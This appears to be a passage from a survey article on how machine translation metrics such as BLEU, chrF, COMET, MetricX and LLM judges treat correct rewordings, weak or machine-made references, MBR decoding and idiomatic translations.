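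In *MSLC25*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) ran a much smaller test, scoring 20 English translations from Czech in both British and American spelling. Polycand-2 gave the American version a higher score in 16 cases, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. CometKiwi scored each version higher nine times and gave two ties. The metric mr7.2.1, a Gemma 3 model with an automatically tuned prompt, gave 11 pairs equal scores and scored the British version higher in seven of the other nine. Specifying the target variety of English changed none of the results.

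Reference-free metrics also accept some serious errors. The CoDrift set contains translations that begin faithfully and then continue with fluent but irrelevant text. Lavie and colleagues report that CometKiwi, MetricX and another trained metric, ReMedy, often score these translations highly. Knowles and colleagues included the output of a barely trained Japanese–Chinese system, which was almost entirely nonsense. The UvA-MT metric scored it about as high as the strong systems that competed at WMT.

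*ACES* paired correct rewordings with minimal errors in 2022, but none of the four WMT sets does this. The newer experiments show both failures separately in trained metrics from 2022 to 2025. The evidence on LLM judges is thinner because the models tested were small or are now old. Results from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano are weak evidence of how a frontier model of late 2026 would score the "Garza" sentence.

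### Which combinations researchers have tested

In the table, "untested" means that none of these studies reports a result for the combination. It shows an outcome where the studies give a clear one for that family.

| Change to the translation | N-gram metrics | Embedding metrics | Trained metrics | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct:** synonym | Tested: marked down | Tested: marked down | Tested: mixed, worst with a reference | Tested: little effect |
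| **Correct:** sentence split in two | Tested: marked down | Tested: marked down | Tested: often marked down | Tested |
| **Correct:** masculine or feminine form where the source allows both | Untested | Untested | Tested: scores differ | Tested only on UvA-MT, which uses word probabilities: scores differ |
| **Unverified:** whole output paraphrased by an LLM | Tested: marked down | Untested | Tested on BLEURT: not marked down | Tested: not marked down |
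| **Error:** antonym, wrong name or wrong number | Tested: often missed | Tested: caught more often | Tested: caught more often | Untested |
| **Error against a correct rewording:** wrong name or number | Tested | Tested | Tested | Untested |
| **Error:** missing sentence | Tested: caught | Tested: caught | Tested: caught | Tested: mostly caught |
| **Error:** fluent invented content | Tested: large drop | Untested | Tested: often accepted | Tested: subtle cases may pass |

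## How far does the choice of reference decide which translations are rewarded?

Controlled tests hold the reference fixed and vary the translation. In an ordinary evaluation, the reference is one of many possible translations, and choosing a different one can reverse the result. Suppose a second translator had written "The panel put off the vote until next week". The table gives BLEU scores for the committee sentences against each reference. A is the correct "The panel put off the ballot until next week" and B is the wrong "The committee postponed the vote until last week".

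| Reference | A (correct) | B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| The committee postponed the vote until next week | 20 | 71 |
| The panel put off the vote until next week | 60 | 21 |
| Both | 60 | 71 |

Against the second reference, A matches 8 of 9 words (all but "ballot"), 6 of 8 bigrams, 4 of 7 trigrams and 2 of 6 4-grams. B no longer gets credit for "committee" and "postponed". It is also one word shorter than the reference, which lowers its score by another 12%.

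With both references, BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in either one. B keeps every match it had with the first reference, so its score stays at 71. Replacing a reference can create or remove matches, but adding one can only create them. Adding a reference can therefore raise the score of a correct rewording without lowering the score of an error that closely resembles one of the references.

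METEOR compares the hypothesis with each reference separately and keeps the best score. Even if it matches only identical words, A now scores 0.88 and B 0.86, so the second reference puts the correct translation narrowly ahead.

A third reference, "They put off the ballot until next week", would raise A's BLEU to 100, because every n-gram in A would then occur in at least one reference. But this happens only if one of the translators thinks of "ballot". Dreyer and Marcu's networks contained billions of translations per sentence, so two or three references cover very few of them.

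### How translationese favours literal output

References are a biased sample of the correct translations. Translators work with the source in front of them and often keep its word order, sentence structure or vocabulary where someone writing freely in the target language would choose differently. They also tend to simplify. Linguists call the resulting style translationese.

The German "Gestern entschied das Gericht" is, word for word, "yesterday ruled the court". If the reference translator keeps the adverb first and writes "Yesterday the court ruled", a system that does the same gets a BLEU score of 100, while one that writes "The court ruled yesterday" gets 64, ignoring capitals. Translators tend to follow the order of the source, so a system that departs from it loses points more often, and these losses do not average out over a test set.

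Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, cite earlier studies of systems trained with back-translation. In this method, developers machine-translate ordinary target-language text into the source language and use the pairs as extra training data. These systems scored about the same on BLEU as systems trained without it, but their output was more fluent according to both human judgments and a language model. Some of the extra fluency probably came from wording that was not in the references.

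### What happened when linguists paraphrased the references

Freitag and colleagues tested whether different references would make BLEU agree better with human judgments. They used the 22 systems that translated 1,997 news sentences from English into German for WMT 2019. Ten professional linguists wrote additional references from scratch, without dictionaries, translation software or the ability to paste text. Other linguists then paraphrased both the official and the additional references.

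An initial trial on 100 sentences failed because the linguists changed very little and the metric scores hardly moved. The researchers then asked them to change as much as possible without altering the meaning. They told the linguists to note the key concepts, write their own version without looking at the original, and adjust anything still too similar. The researchers also suggested starting the sentence at a different point, using synonyms and changing the structure.

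One source headline is about the bells of St. Martin's falling silent as churches in Harlem struggle. The standard German translation follows the English clause by clause. In one paraphrase, the problems of Harlem's churches are making the bells fall silent, and in another, the churches are struggling with problems and so the bells no longer ring.

Raters scored each reference from 0 to 100 on how well it conveyed the English source. The last column shows how closely BLEU's ranking of the 22 systems agreed with the human ranking (Kendall's τ) when BLEU used only that reference.

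| Reference | Adequacy | BLEU's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Additional | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Official, paraphrased | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Additional, paraphrased | 80.8 | 0.77 |

The 22 systems form 231 pairs. BLEU ordered about 32 of them differently from people at a τ of 0.72, and about 24 at a τ of 0.79. The improvement is modest and comes from one test set in one language direction. Freitag and colleagues point out that any metric does fairly well on the full set, because the best systems are easy to tell from the worst. A small gain there can mean a larger one among close competitors.

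They also report that every modern metric they tested, including embedding metrics, agreed better with human raters when it used paraphrased references. Scoring with paraphrased references ranked systems in the same order as human raters even in two cases where standard references were known to do badly: systems trained with back-translation, and systems whose output a second model had rewritten.

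The paraphrases gave better rankings even though raters considered them slightly less accurate, so the reference rated most accurate is not necessarily the most useful. Freitag and colleagues suspect that part of the accuracy gap comes from the rating method, since a translation that follows the source's word order is easier to check.

BLEU scores were much lower with the paraphrases, because fewer n-grams matched. The n-grams that still match a heavily reworded reference are probably those that most good translations need, such as names, technical terms and fixed phrases. A literal system no longer gets extra matches for following the source's word order. This would explain why paraphrased references rank systems more fairly, although the experiment did not test this directly. Developers have since tuned systems against paraphrased references too.

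### Why adding references helps less than replacing them

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for several references, so the obvious remedy is to collect more of them. Freitag and colleagues found that it helped less than expected:

| References given to BLEU | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Official only | 0.72 |
| Official and additional | 0.75 |
| Both paraphrases | 0.79 |
| All four | 0.75 |

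Two standard references probably share the same translationese, so together they still favour literal output. Two paraphrases did no better than the best single paraphrase. Adding the paraphrases to the standard references changed nothing, because the n-grams that matched a paraphrase mostly matched a standard reference already. A literal output keeps all the credit it got from the standard references, as in the committee example.

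Freitag and colleagues did better by using the reference that raters had scored highest for each sentence. This gave a τ of 0.78 when they chose between the two standard references and 0.79 when they chose among all four. The average adequacy of these mixed sets rose to 92.8 and 95.3, but part of this increase isn't real, because each reference had only three ratings per sentence and picking the highest score also favors references whose raters happened to be generous.

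Bawden and colleagues generated more references by having a neural model paraphrase the English references from WMT 2019. They trained it on about 20 million sentences and their paraphrases. To vary the output, they sorted sentences into 256 types by meaning or grammatical structure and trained the model to write a paraphrase of a given type. They also tried a simpler method, sampling each word at random from the model's more likely options.

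The extra references gave BLEU many more matches, raising the average score from 29.8 with the official reference alone to 40.1 with five sampled paraphrases and 47.3 with twenty. Agreement with human ratings usually improved, and more varied paraphrases helped more, but the gains were moderate at best. Human paraphrases written to be as different as possible gave the best system rankings, but even they helped only slightly.

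The accuracy of the paraphrases mattered surprisingly little. Raters gave the sampled paraphrases the lowest adequacy score of the automatic methods they checked, yet at the sentence level these worked better as references than the human paraphrases. BLEU uses only the n-grams in the references, so a flawed paraphrase can still supply useful ones.

Most of the added variety also missed the wording that systems produce. To show this, Bawden and colleagues found n-grams that at least 75% of the better systems had used but the official reference lacked, and forced the model to write a paraphrase containing each one. To limit overfitting, they took the n-grams from half of the systems and evaluated the other half. These targeted paraphrases were much less varied than the human ones (0.19 against 0.80, where 0 means the same words and 1 means no words in common). But on the 500 German-to-English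 sentences with human paraphrases, the targeted paraphrases raised BLEU to 56.5, compared with 48.9 for the human ones.

A developer can't use this method for a fair evaluation, because it needs the systems' outputs and human ratings in advance. It works as an upper bound, and it shows how inefficient blind paraphrasing is, because no system wrote most of the alternatives a person can think of.

Scoring against several human references can even rank a system above the people who wrote them. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) used 1,357 Chinese sentences with four English translations each. They scored each human translation against the other three and averaged the results, then scored Google Translate's output against three references at a time and averaged those results too.

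| | BLEU | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 38.2 | 33.1 | 0.69 |
| Google Translate | 41.8 | 32.6 | 0.68 |

The machine scored 3.6 points higher than the human translators on BLEU, but very slightly lower on METEOR and BERTScore. The bias was stronger in image captioning, where a system scored 30.3 on BLEU and people scored 19.5. The system also scored higher on BERTScore. No one rated the translations, so the experiment does not prove that the human ones were better. But one human translation scored 38 against three others, which shows how far competent translators differ. A system tends to produce the most common phrasing, which is more likely to match at least one of the references.

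### Weak references at WMT 2025

All these experiments assume that the references are correct, and rewording a reference doesn't fix its mistakes. At WMT 2025, professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 of the 16 language pairs. Human raters scored these references alongside the systems' outputs, so Lavie and colleagues could check whether metrics did worse where the references were weak.

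They compared two groups of language pairs. In five pairs, including English to Estonian and English to Icelandic, the reference was clearly better than every system. In three, it was mediocre: around tenth of 19 for English to Russian, around twelfth of 19 for English to Chinese, and around tenth of 21 for Czech to German. For each metric, they calculated how much its system-level agreement with human raters changed from the strong-reference group to the weak one:

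| Metric | Uses a reference? | Change with weak references |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Yes | −0.163 |
| chrF | Yes | −0.152 |
| BLEU | Yes | −0.151 |
| BERTScore | Yes | −0.148 |
| spBLEU | Yes | −0.143 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.030 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | +0.178 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | +0.199 |
| Command R7B | No | +0.201 |

The n-gram and embedding metrics lost the most. These metrics had done surprisingly well overall that year, so their good results depended on good references. Both kinds lost as much as each other, which makes sense because neither takes the source as input. COMET-22 does, but Gain and colleagues found that COMET barely responds to the source, so COMET-22's smaller loss may have more to do with its training on human ratings.

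The small LLM judges never receive the reference, so a worse reference cannot explain their gains, and the two groups must differ in other ways. The weak-reference group consists of translation into Russian, Chinese and German, which small models handle much better than Icelandic or Estonian. The strong-reference group also includes English to Egyptian Arabic, where many systems wrote standard Arabic by mistake. Metrics that compare wording with a good Egyptian reference could catch this mistake easily, which would inflate their results for that group.

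The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction is plausible. GPT-4.1, a strong judge that did not use the references, lost only 0.03, so a difference in difficulty between the two groups is unlikely to explain the whole drop of about 0.15. The comparison covers only eight language pairs.

### Are human references still the best translations?

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected the WMT evaluations from 2022 to 2024 in which annotators had used MQM to mark errors in the human reference as well as in the systems' outputs. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year it ranked second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish. English to German had two references, which ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

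Annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair. The highest figures partly reflect stricter annotation. In the 2022 English–Chinese data, 86% of the reference segments contained an error, but the reference still ranked first.

The margins in 2024 were also small. The best system beat the reference by 0.13 MQM points per segment for Japanese to Chinese, 0.27 for English to German and 0.43 for English to Spanish. A minor error counts as one point, so a margin of 0.13 is equivalent to about one extra minor error in the reference every eight segments. Using ESA ratings and a wider range of languages, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, found the human reference in the top group of statistically indistinguishable entries in 7 of 11 language pairs. By 2024, human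 references were no longer reliably better than the best systems, but they were usually not much worse.

Even a few minor errors in a reference are a problem for a metric that treats it as the standard. Kim and colleagues tested how damage to the reference affects metric scores. They took 705 English passages with post-edited translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and damaged each reference in seven ways, such as adding typos, reversing a negation, or replacing the text with a translation into a third language. They scored the same hypothesis against the clean reference and the damaged one. A metric fails on a passage if the score is higher with the damaged reference. Three of the eight metrics tested don't use the reference, so they can't pass or fail.

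The entity-swap test used software to find the names of people, places and organizations in each reference. GPT-5.5 then suggested a different name of the same type for each one, so a painting by Vicente Siso became a painting by Pablo Picasso. The test left out passages without names, which reduced it to between 347 and 425 passages per language. The table shows the failure rates and, for the same test, how many of the 36 pairs among nine translation systems changed order.

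| Metric | Failures, names swapped | Failures, wrong language | System pairs reversed, names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 98% | 0% | 6–8 |
| BERTScore | 95% | 0% | 5–7 |
| UniTE (trained) | 65% | 4% | 4–5 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 27% | 12% | 2–3 |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 23% | 14% | 1–3 |

Something other than insensitivity to names must explain the near-total failure of chrF and BERTScore. Replacing a name in the reference should normally lower the score of a translation that contains the original name, but the average chrF rose by 43 points. In the one example that Kim and colleagues print, the clean German reference means "When it is charged, I have a running time of about 4 hours", and the swapped version means roughly "Weber charged, it lasts about 4 hours". The whole sentence changed, along with the supposed name.

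The most likely explanation is that the swapped references came from a different translation whose wording was much closer to the hypothesis. In support of this, chrF rose by 49 points for the passages with the fewest names to swap and by 33 for those with the most, as one would expect if the swaps themselves lowered the score and the different wording raised it.

The test therefore sets similar wording against a wrong name, much as the harder examples in *ACES* set it against a factual error, and the result is the same. chrF and BERTScore are higher with a reference that resembles the hypothesis but names the wrong person than with a correct reference in different words. xCOMET and MetricX usually did not show this pattern, probably because they also compare the hypothesis with the source.

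The metrics did much better on the other six kinds of damage, which don't show this pattern. When a negation in the reference was reversed, each metric failed in only 2% to 7% of passages. When the reference was replaced with a translation into a third language, chrF hardly ever failed, but xCOMET and MetricX failed in 12% and 14% of passages. MetricX's average score dropped by only 0.8 points on its 25-point scale with the third-language reference, compared with 7.1 when the reference was a neighbouring sentence from the same document. Trained metrics compare meaning across languages, so they still score a German hypothesis as a good match for a Spanish reference.

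Kim and colleagues also ran a test with natural errors that is more informative about correct rewordings. They took one of the two English–German references from 2024, kept the 288 segments in which annotators had found no errors, and scored these as system output against the other reference.

| Metric | Other reference also error-free (73 segments) | Other reference has errors (215 segments) |
|---|---|---|
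| chrF | 59.9 | 52.2 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.961 | 0.910 |
| CometKiwi-XXL (no reference) | 0.963 | 0.895 |

When two human translations have no marked errors, scoring one against the other gives a chrF of only 60 but a nearly perfect xCOMET score. This directly measures how much each metric deducts for correct translations that differ in wording. The drop in the last column is harder to attribute to the flawed reference, because CometKiwi, which never receives the reference, fell by slightly more than xCOMET. The second group of segments was probably harder to translate.

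### References that start as machine output

For 2026, WMT changed how it makes references. The organisers planned to have people post-edit machine translations, or to generate and select references automatically, instead of commissioning translations from scratch. The test data label each reference as "human", "postedit" or "pseudo".

Post-editing saves work because the editor changes only what is wrong, so the reference keeps much of one system's wording. Suppose the draft is "The panel put off the ballot until last week" and the editor corrects "last" to "next". The reference is now identical to A, which scores 100 on BLEU. The uncorrected draft scores 75 despite having the wrong week, while a different system's correct translation, "The committee postponed the vote until next week", scores 21.

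Post-editing can also make n-gram metrics look better than they are. *LocQE* (2026) evaluated metrics on data from a commercial translation process, in which an AI system and then a person edited a machine translation. Metrics that compare surface wording agreed with human ratings much better than in earlier research, which the paper attributes to the post-editing. When all the versions come from one draft, most of the differences between them are corrections, so counting differences comes close to counting errors. But some edits are a matter of taste. In a sample of English–German passages, raters preferred the human-edited version 61% of the time and the original machine translation 14% of the time.

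To build the pseudo-references, Kanojia and colleagues translated 3,277 documents with seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several smaller translation models with downloadable weights. They used up to five prompts, which produced about 80,000 candidates, and scored every candidate with three reference-free metrics (MetricX-24, CometKiwi and xCOMET).

The first selector ranked the candidates for each document separately by MetricX and CometKiwi, and kept the one with the best average rank. The 154 documents that the language detector flagged came from this selector. Out of 198 documents for each English-source language pair, it chose a candidate in the wrong language for 63 of the Belarusian ones, 54 of the Kazakh ones and 14 of the Armenian ones. Most of the 154 were video transcripts.

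Two fixes were partly successful. Choosing the candidate that most resembled the others only reduced the count to 87, because several models had made the same mistake and their Russian translations resembled one another. Having GPT-5.5 edit every selected document reduced it to 19, nearly all of them false alarms in which the detector misclassified Indonesian as Malay. But GPT-5.5 rewrote more than 98% of the documents, although fewer than 5% had the problem.

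The final selector used MetricX alone, with a penalty for the wrong language. It expressed each candidate's score as z, the number of standard deviations above the average for that document, and calculated

selection score = z − 3p

where p is the detector's confidence that the text is in the wrong language, or 0 if the language is right. A candidate that was certainly in the wrong language lost three standard deviations. No wrong-language documents remained. Without the penalty, the same selector would have chosen 162, with an average MetricX score only 0.05 better on the 25-point scale. MetricX hardly distinguished fluent Russian from correct Kazakh.

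Human raters later scored the pseudo-references along with the competing systems. Where the selector had kept a translation by a frontier model, the references were within two ESA points of the strongest systems. Where it had kept one by a smaller specialised translation model, they were 14 to 17 points behind, and 24 behind on the video transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations scored about the same in both groups, so the second group's documents were not harder, and the metrics had scored worse translations higher. The metrics were particularly bad at telling good candidates apart. On human-rated data from 2025, each of the three agreed with people about which of two translations of a passage was better only 56% to 58% of the time, barely better than guessing.

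Even so, chrF ranked systems about as well with the pseudo-references as with human ones. Kanojia and colleagues tested this on 1,363 segments that also had a human translation written from scratch. They ranked 30 systems by chrF against each type of reference and compared the rankings with the human ratings. Kendall's τ was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human translations. Freitag and colleagues noted that systems are easier to rank when their quality varies widely, and a wide range may also hide differences among the best systems. The test used only chrF, and it could not cover the ten language pairs that had no human reference.

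GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score of any system against the pseudo-references, 64.0, but human raters placed it eighth. Its own translations made up 23% of those references, so some of its lead probably came from matching its own wording, while other systems lost points for equally good or better translations phrased differently. Kanojia and colleagues recorded which model produced each reference, so an evaluator can remove a system's own translations from the references before scoring it.

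## Do people prefer translations that n-gram metrics mark down?

People often prefer these translations. In several experiments, a system moved away from the wording of the references and scored lower on BLEU but higher with human raters. In others, the low score reflected worse translations, and BLEU alone was not enough to distinguish the two cases.

### A system that people ranked first and BLEU ranked sixth

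Callison-Burch and colleagues report that the entry with the highest human ratings came sixth of seven on BLEU in the Arabic-to-English track of a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency. Two English speakers rated each sentence, first for fluency and then for adequacy with a reference translation in front of them. The top-rated entry produced the "will not attend" translation of the Kharazi sentence.

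For this entry, English speakers who knew no Arabic picked among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. The other six entries were statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same data, and most of their developers had tuned them to maximize BLEU. BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in adequacy ratings among those six, but only 14% (R² = 0.14) when the human-aided entry, which chose its words differently, was included.

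Callison-Burch and colleagues then compared Systran, a system built on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems for French to English. They trained one statistical system on about 15 million words per language and the other on a sixty-fourth of that. The smaller training set lowered that system's BLEU score almost to Systran's, but Systran still scored lowest. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran's quality.

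### Tuning on paraphrased references

Systems of very different design can differ in many ways besides wording. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) compared two more similar systems. They rebuilt the best English-to-German system from WMT 2019 twice, using the same data. In one version they kept whatever raised BLEU against standard references, and in the other they kept whatever raised BLEU against heavily paraphrased ones. They made these choices on 2018 test data and compared the two versions on 2019 data.

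Linguists rated 1,000 sentences for overall quality while seeing the source. Others saw only the two German outputs and chose the more fluent one.

| | Tuned on standard references | Tuned on paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, standard reference | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Quality, from 0 to 6 | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

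A developer who relied on the first row would have rejected the better system. With the paraphrased reference, the better system scored higher, but by only 0.3 points. Its deficit on standard references also depended on the translator, falling from 5.2 points to 2.3 when a second standard reference was used.

Some techniques raised BLEU against one reference but lowered it against the other. Combining the predictions of four models raised ordinary BLEU from 41.1 to 43.6 on the 2019 data but lowered BLEU against the paraphrases from 13.6 to 13.3. Freitag and colleagues suspect that combining models favours average wording because it selects phrases that all the models predict. Back-translation had the opposite effect, lowering ordinary BLEU from 42.3 to 39.4 and raising the paraphrased score from 12.6 to 13.1.

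For "Tomorrow's a different beast", the system tuned on standard references wrote "Morgen ist ein anderes Biest", a word-for-word copy of the English that doesn't work in German. The other system wrote "Morgen ist alles anders" (tomorrow everything is different). Much of the first system's BLEU lead came from stock phrases such as "Er sagte, dass" (he said that). When the systems were scored against the paraphrased references, the n-grams that favoured the second system had more content, such as "Menschen ums Leben kamen" (people lost their lives).

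### Choosing a translation by its agreement with other candidates

A translation model assigns a probability to every possible output. Developers normally use beam search, which builds a sentence word by word and keeps the few most probable beginnings at each step. The resulting sentence is highly probable and often literal. For a German report that an outbreak had come "mit Ansage", beam search gave "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", while a human translator wrote "The outbreak occurred 'predictably'". The model assigned the human version a far lower probability.

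Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, used a different procedure, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding:

1. Draw 1,000 translations of the sentence at random from the model, so that probable wordings turn up more often.
2. Take one of them as the candidate and treat all 1,000 as pseudo-references.
3. Score the candidate against each pseudo-reference with a metric, and average the scores.
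4. Repeat for every candidate and output the one with the highest average.

In symbols, with u as the metric and N as the number of samples, the output is the candidate h that maximizes

(1/N) × Σ u(h, y), summed over all samples y

No human reference is involved. The procedure needs a million metric scores per sentence, and its result depends heavily on the metric. Suppose a model produced only three samples, the committee sentences from earlier, and the metric was sentence-level BLEU:

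| Candidate | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The committee postponed the vote until next week | 100 | 71 | 21 | 64 |
| 2. The committee postponed the vote until last week | 71 | 100 | 7 | 59 |
| 3. The panel put off the ballot until next week | 20 | 7 | 100 | 42 |

BLEU ranks a correct translation first here, but only because its wording is the most common. The correct rewording ranks last, below the sentence with the wrong week. A metric that treated candidates 1 and 3 as equivalent would count their agreement in favour of both.

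Freitag and colleagues tested several metrics in this role for English to German. Professional translators marked errors using MQM, and the table gives the average penalty points per sentence, so lower is better. All the BLEU scores use the same human reference.

| Output | BLEU | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 2.14 |
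| MBR with YiSi-1 | 34.2 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.1 | 29.2 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.2 | 25.4 | 1.66 |
| A second human translation | 31.5 | 0.39 |

Among the machine outputs, raters found only the two chosen with BLEURT significantly better than beam search, and those two had the lowest BLEU scores in the table. The human translation also scored below beam search on BLEU, but raters gave it less than a fifth of beam search's penalty. Output chosen with YiSi-1, an embedding metric, was much like beam search's and got the worst score from raters. The evidence that the BLEURT-chosen translations are better comes from the human ratings, since the procedure selected those translations for their high BLEURT scores.

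The translations with freer wording had fewer major content errors. Between beam search and the newer BLEURT version, major omissions fell from 18 to 7, and major errors from terminology that did not fit the context fell from 151 to 98. For German to English, BLEURT again lowered BLEU (from 33.1 to 28.4) and the penalty (from 0.35 to 0.27), but the drop in the penalty was not statistically significant.

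### A literary translation with half the BLEU score

The largest gap between n-gram scores and human preference comes from fiction. In *(Perhaps) Beyond Human Translation*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) built TransAgents, in which copies of GPT-4-Turbo take the roles of staff at a translation company. One translates a chapter, another adapts it to the target culture, a third proofreads, and editors criticise each draft. The test set was 240 chapters of Chinese web novels with two English references.

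TransAgents scored 25.0 on BLEU, against 47.8 for GPT-4-Turbo translating alone. Most of the drop came at the translation stage, after which the score was 28.8. GPT-4o, used as a judge, gave the finished TransAgents chapters 87.7 out of 100 and the GPT-4-Turbo chapters 85.8.

American readers then compared passages of about 150 words without seeing the Chinese. They chose TransAgents over GPT-4-Turbo 55.6% of the time and over the human reference 52.1% of the time. The margins were slim, and the readers barely agreed with one another (Cohen's κ of 0.11 and 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Preference for TransAgents over GPT-4-Turbo also varied by genre, from 39% for science fiction to 78% for fantasy romance. These results show that halving the BLEU score did not put readers off, but they do not show a clear preference for the lower-scoring translations.

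Wu and colleagues rephrased a set of Chinese-to-English references with entirely different vocabulary to show how far BLEU can fall without a loss of meaning. BLEU dropped from 100 to 12.5, while CometKiwi stayed at 82.7. They relied on CometKiwi to confirm that the rephrasing kept the meaning.

### When a low score is a true warning

Some free translations lose content. In one scene, a child asks whether his parents can be saved, and a man called Jason picks him up, boasts that the doctor can save even the dead, and jokes about adopting him. TransAgents left out the whole exchange with Jason, and GPT-4-Turbo left out part of it. Omissions and paraphrases both reduce n-gram matches, so a low BLEU score doesn't show which has occurred. Readers who never see the source can't tell either, and may prefer the shorter version. Two professional translators who saw the Chinese text of a randomly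 chosen chapter praised TransAgents' style. One mentioned omissions but thought they made the text more concise.

TransAgents also did worse on short texts. On a sample from WMT 2024, it scored 13 BLEU points below GPT-4-Turbo for English to Chinese, and its CometKiwi score was also lower (75.5 against 79.3). It turned "Adapt the old, accommodate the new to solve issue" into a polished Chinese slogan about heritage and innovation meeting contemporary challenges. Wu and colleagues found that the agents often misjudged the style and embellished the source when they had no long text to work from.

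The decoding experiments provide the clearest warnings, because professional translators rated every output from 0 to 6. Freitag and colleagues repeated MBR decoding with a model a quarter of the size. They also tried choosing the candidate with the highest score from COMET-QE, which uses no reference, instead of comparing samples with each other.

| Output | BLEU | BLEURT 0.2 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
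| Large model, beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 4.47 |
| Large model, MBR with BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 4.67 |
| Small model, beam search | 32.2 | 69.7 | 4.31 |
| Small model, MBR with BLEURT | 21.8 | 70.5 | 3.55 |
| Large model, best by COMET-QE 2020 | 20.1 | 39.8 | 4.05 |
| Large model, best by COMET-QE 2021 | 15.2 | 63.1 | 3.44 |

MBR decoding with BLEURT lowered the large model's BLEU score by 9 points and the small model's by 10. Raters preferred the large model's new output but strongly disliked the small model's. MBR decoding picks the sample that agrees most with the others, and a weak model produces many poor samples, so agreement with them is a poor sign of quality. BLEURT still scored the small model's worse output slightly higher. It gave low scores to the COMET-QE selections, some of which had nothing to do with the source, but ranked the two models' selections in the wrong order.

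The system tuned on paraphrased references also made small errors of this kind. It translated "run", in a sentence about a run that 32% of people supported, as "Ansturm" (a rush or onslaught), where the literal "Lauf" was better.

### Do neural metrics accept idiomatic translations?

Idioms show whether a metric can reward a translation that departs from the source's wording. Large language models depart from it more than older systems did. Raunak, Menezes and colleagues (2023), in *Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?*, compared two GPT-3-series models with conventional translation systems. They used software to link each source word to its counterpart in the translation, then counted the source words that had no counterpart and measured how much the word order had changed. For "He survived by the skin of his teeth", a conventional system translated the idiom word for word as "par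 la peau de ses dents", while GPT-3 wrote "de justesse" (narrowly), which has no counterpart for "skin".

Human annotators then compared 100 translations in each of six language directions. They rated Microsoft Translator's version more literal 277 times and GPT's 193 times, and rated the rest equal. They weren't asked which translation was better, and Raunak and colleagues used COMET-QE to measure quality. On artificial English sentences containing idioms, it scored GPT's German translations 5.9 points above Microsoft's, but on sentences with ordinary descriptive phrases, GPT was 2.5 points behind. Raunak and colleagues warned that COMET-QE might penalize less literal translations, in which case GPT's lead on idioms was larger than the scores showed.

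A later study shows that the worry was justified for many metrics of this kind. In *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) wrote 163 sets, each with an English sentence containing an idiom, a literal translation and an idiomatic one, in nine target languages. For "That name doesn't ring a bell", the literal Spanish is "Ese nombre no toca una campana", which refers to an actual bell, and the idiomatic version is "Ese nombre no me suena". They also joined the sentences into passages of two to five sentences. For each metric, they divided the average score of the literal translations by that of the idiomatic ones (or the reverse for MetricX, where lower is better), so a result above 1 means that the metric scores the wrong, literal translations better on average.

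Of 11 trained reference-free metrics and 10 LLM judges, most favoured the literal versions. Only Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model used as a judge, and the two larger versions of MetricX-24 consistently rated the idiomatic versions higher. Only Gemma 4 31B also ranked passages correctly when some of their idioms were translated literally and others were not. Older metrics and smaller models did worst.

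No reference was used, so the bias must come from the comparison with the source or from training. A likely cause is that the words of a literal translation closely match the source's words, as "campana" matches "bell". The data set has only 15 sentences for most languages, and the longer passages reuse the same sentences. The study tested no commercial frontier model, and its best judge was among the largest it tried, so stronger judges may well do better.

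Low neural metric scores for translations of idioms can still reflect poor translation. Liu, Ghosh and Jiang (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation*, found that MetricX-24 and xCOMET rated machine translations of sentences with verbal idioms such as "spill the beans" lower than translations of other sentences. Human ratings of the top WMT systems from 2017 to 2024 were also lower when the source contained such an idiom or a similar verb phrase, while ratings of human translations fell much less. The gap was more consistent in the metrics' scores than in the human ratings, so some of the gap in the metrics' scores could be a penalty on good idiomatic translations, although the two comparisons used different sentences.

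### Do neural metrics agree with the readers of novels?

Overlap metrics work poorly for literary translation. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a paper on translating memes, cites a systematic review of literary translation by LLMs. In that review, overlap metrics broadly agreed with experts or readers in only one of the seven studies that reported both overlap scores and human judgments. The paper also cites evidence that automatic judges may penalize creative solutions.

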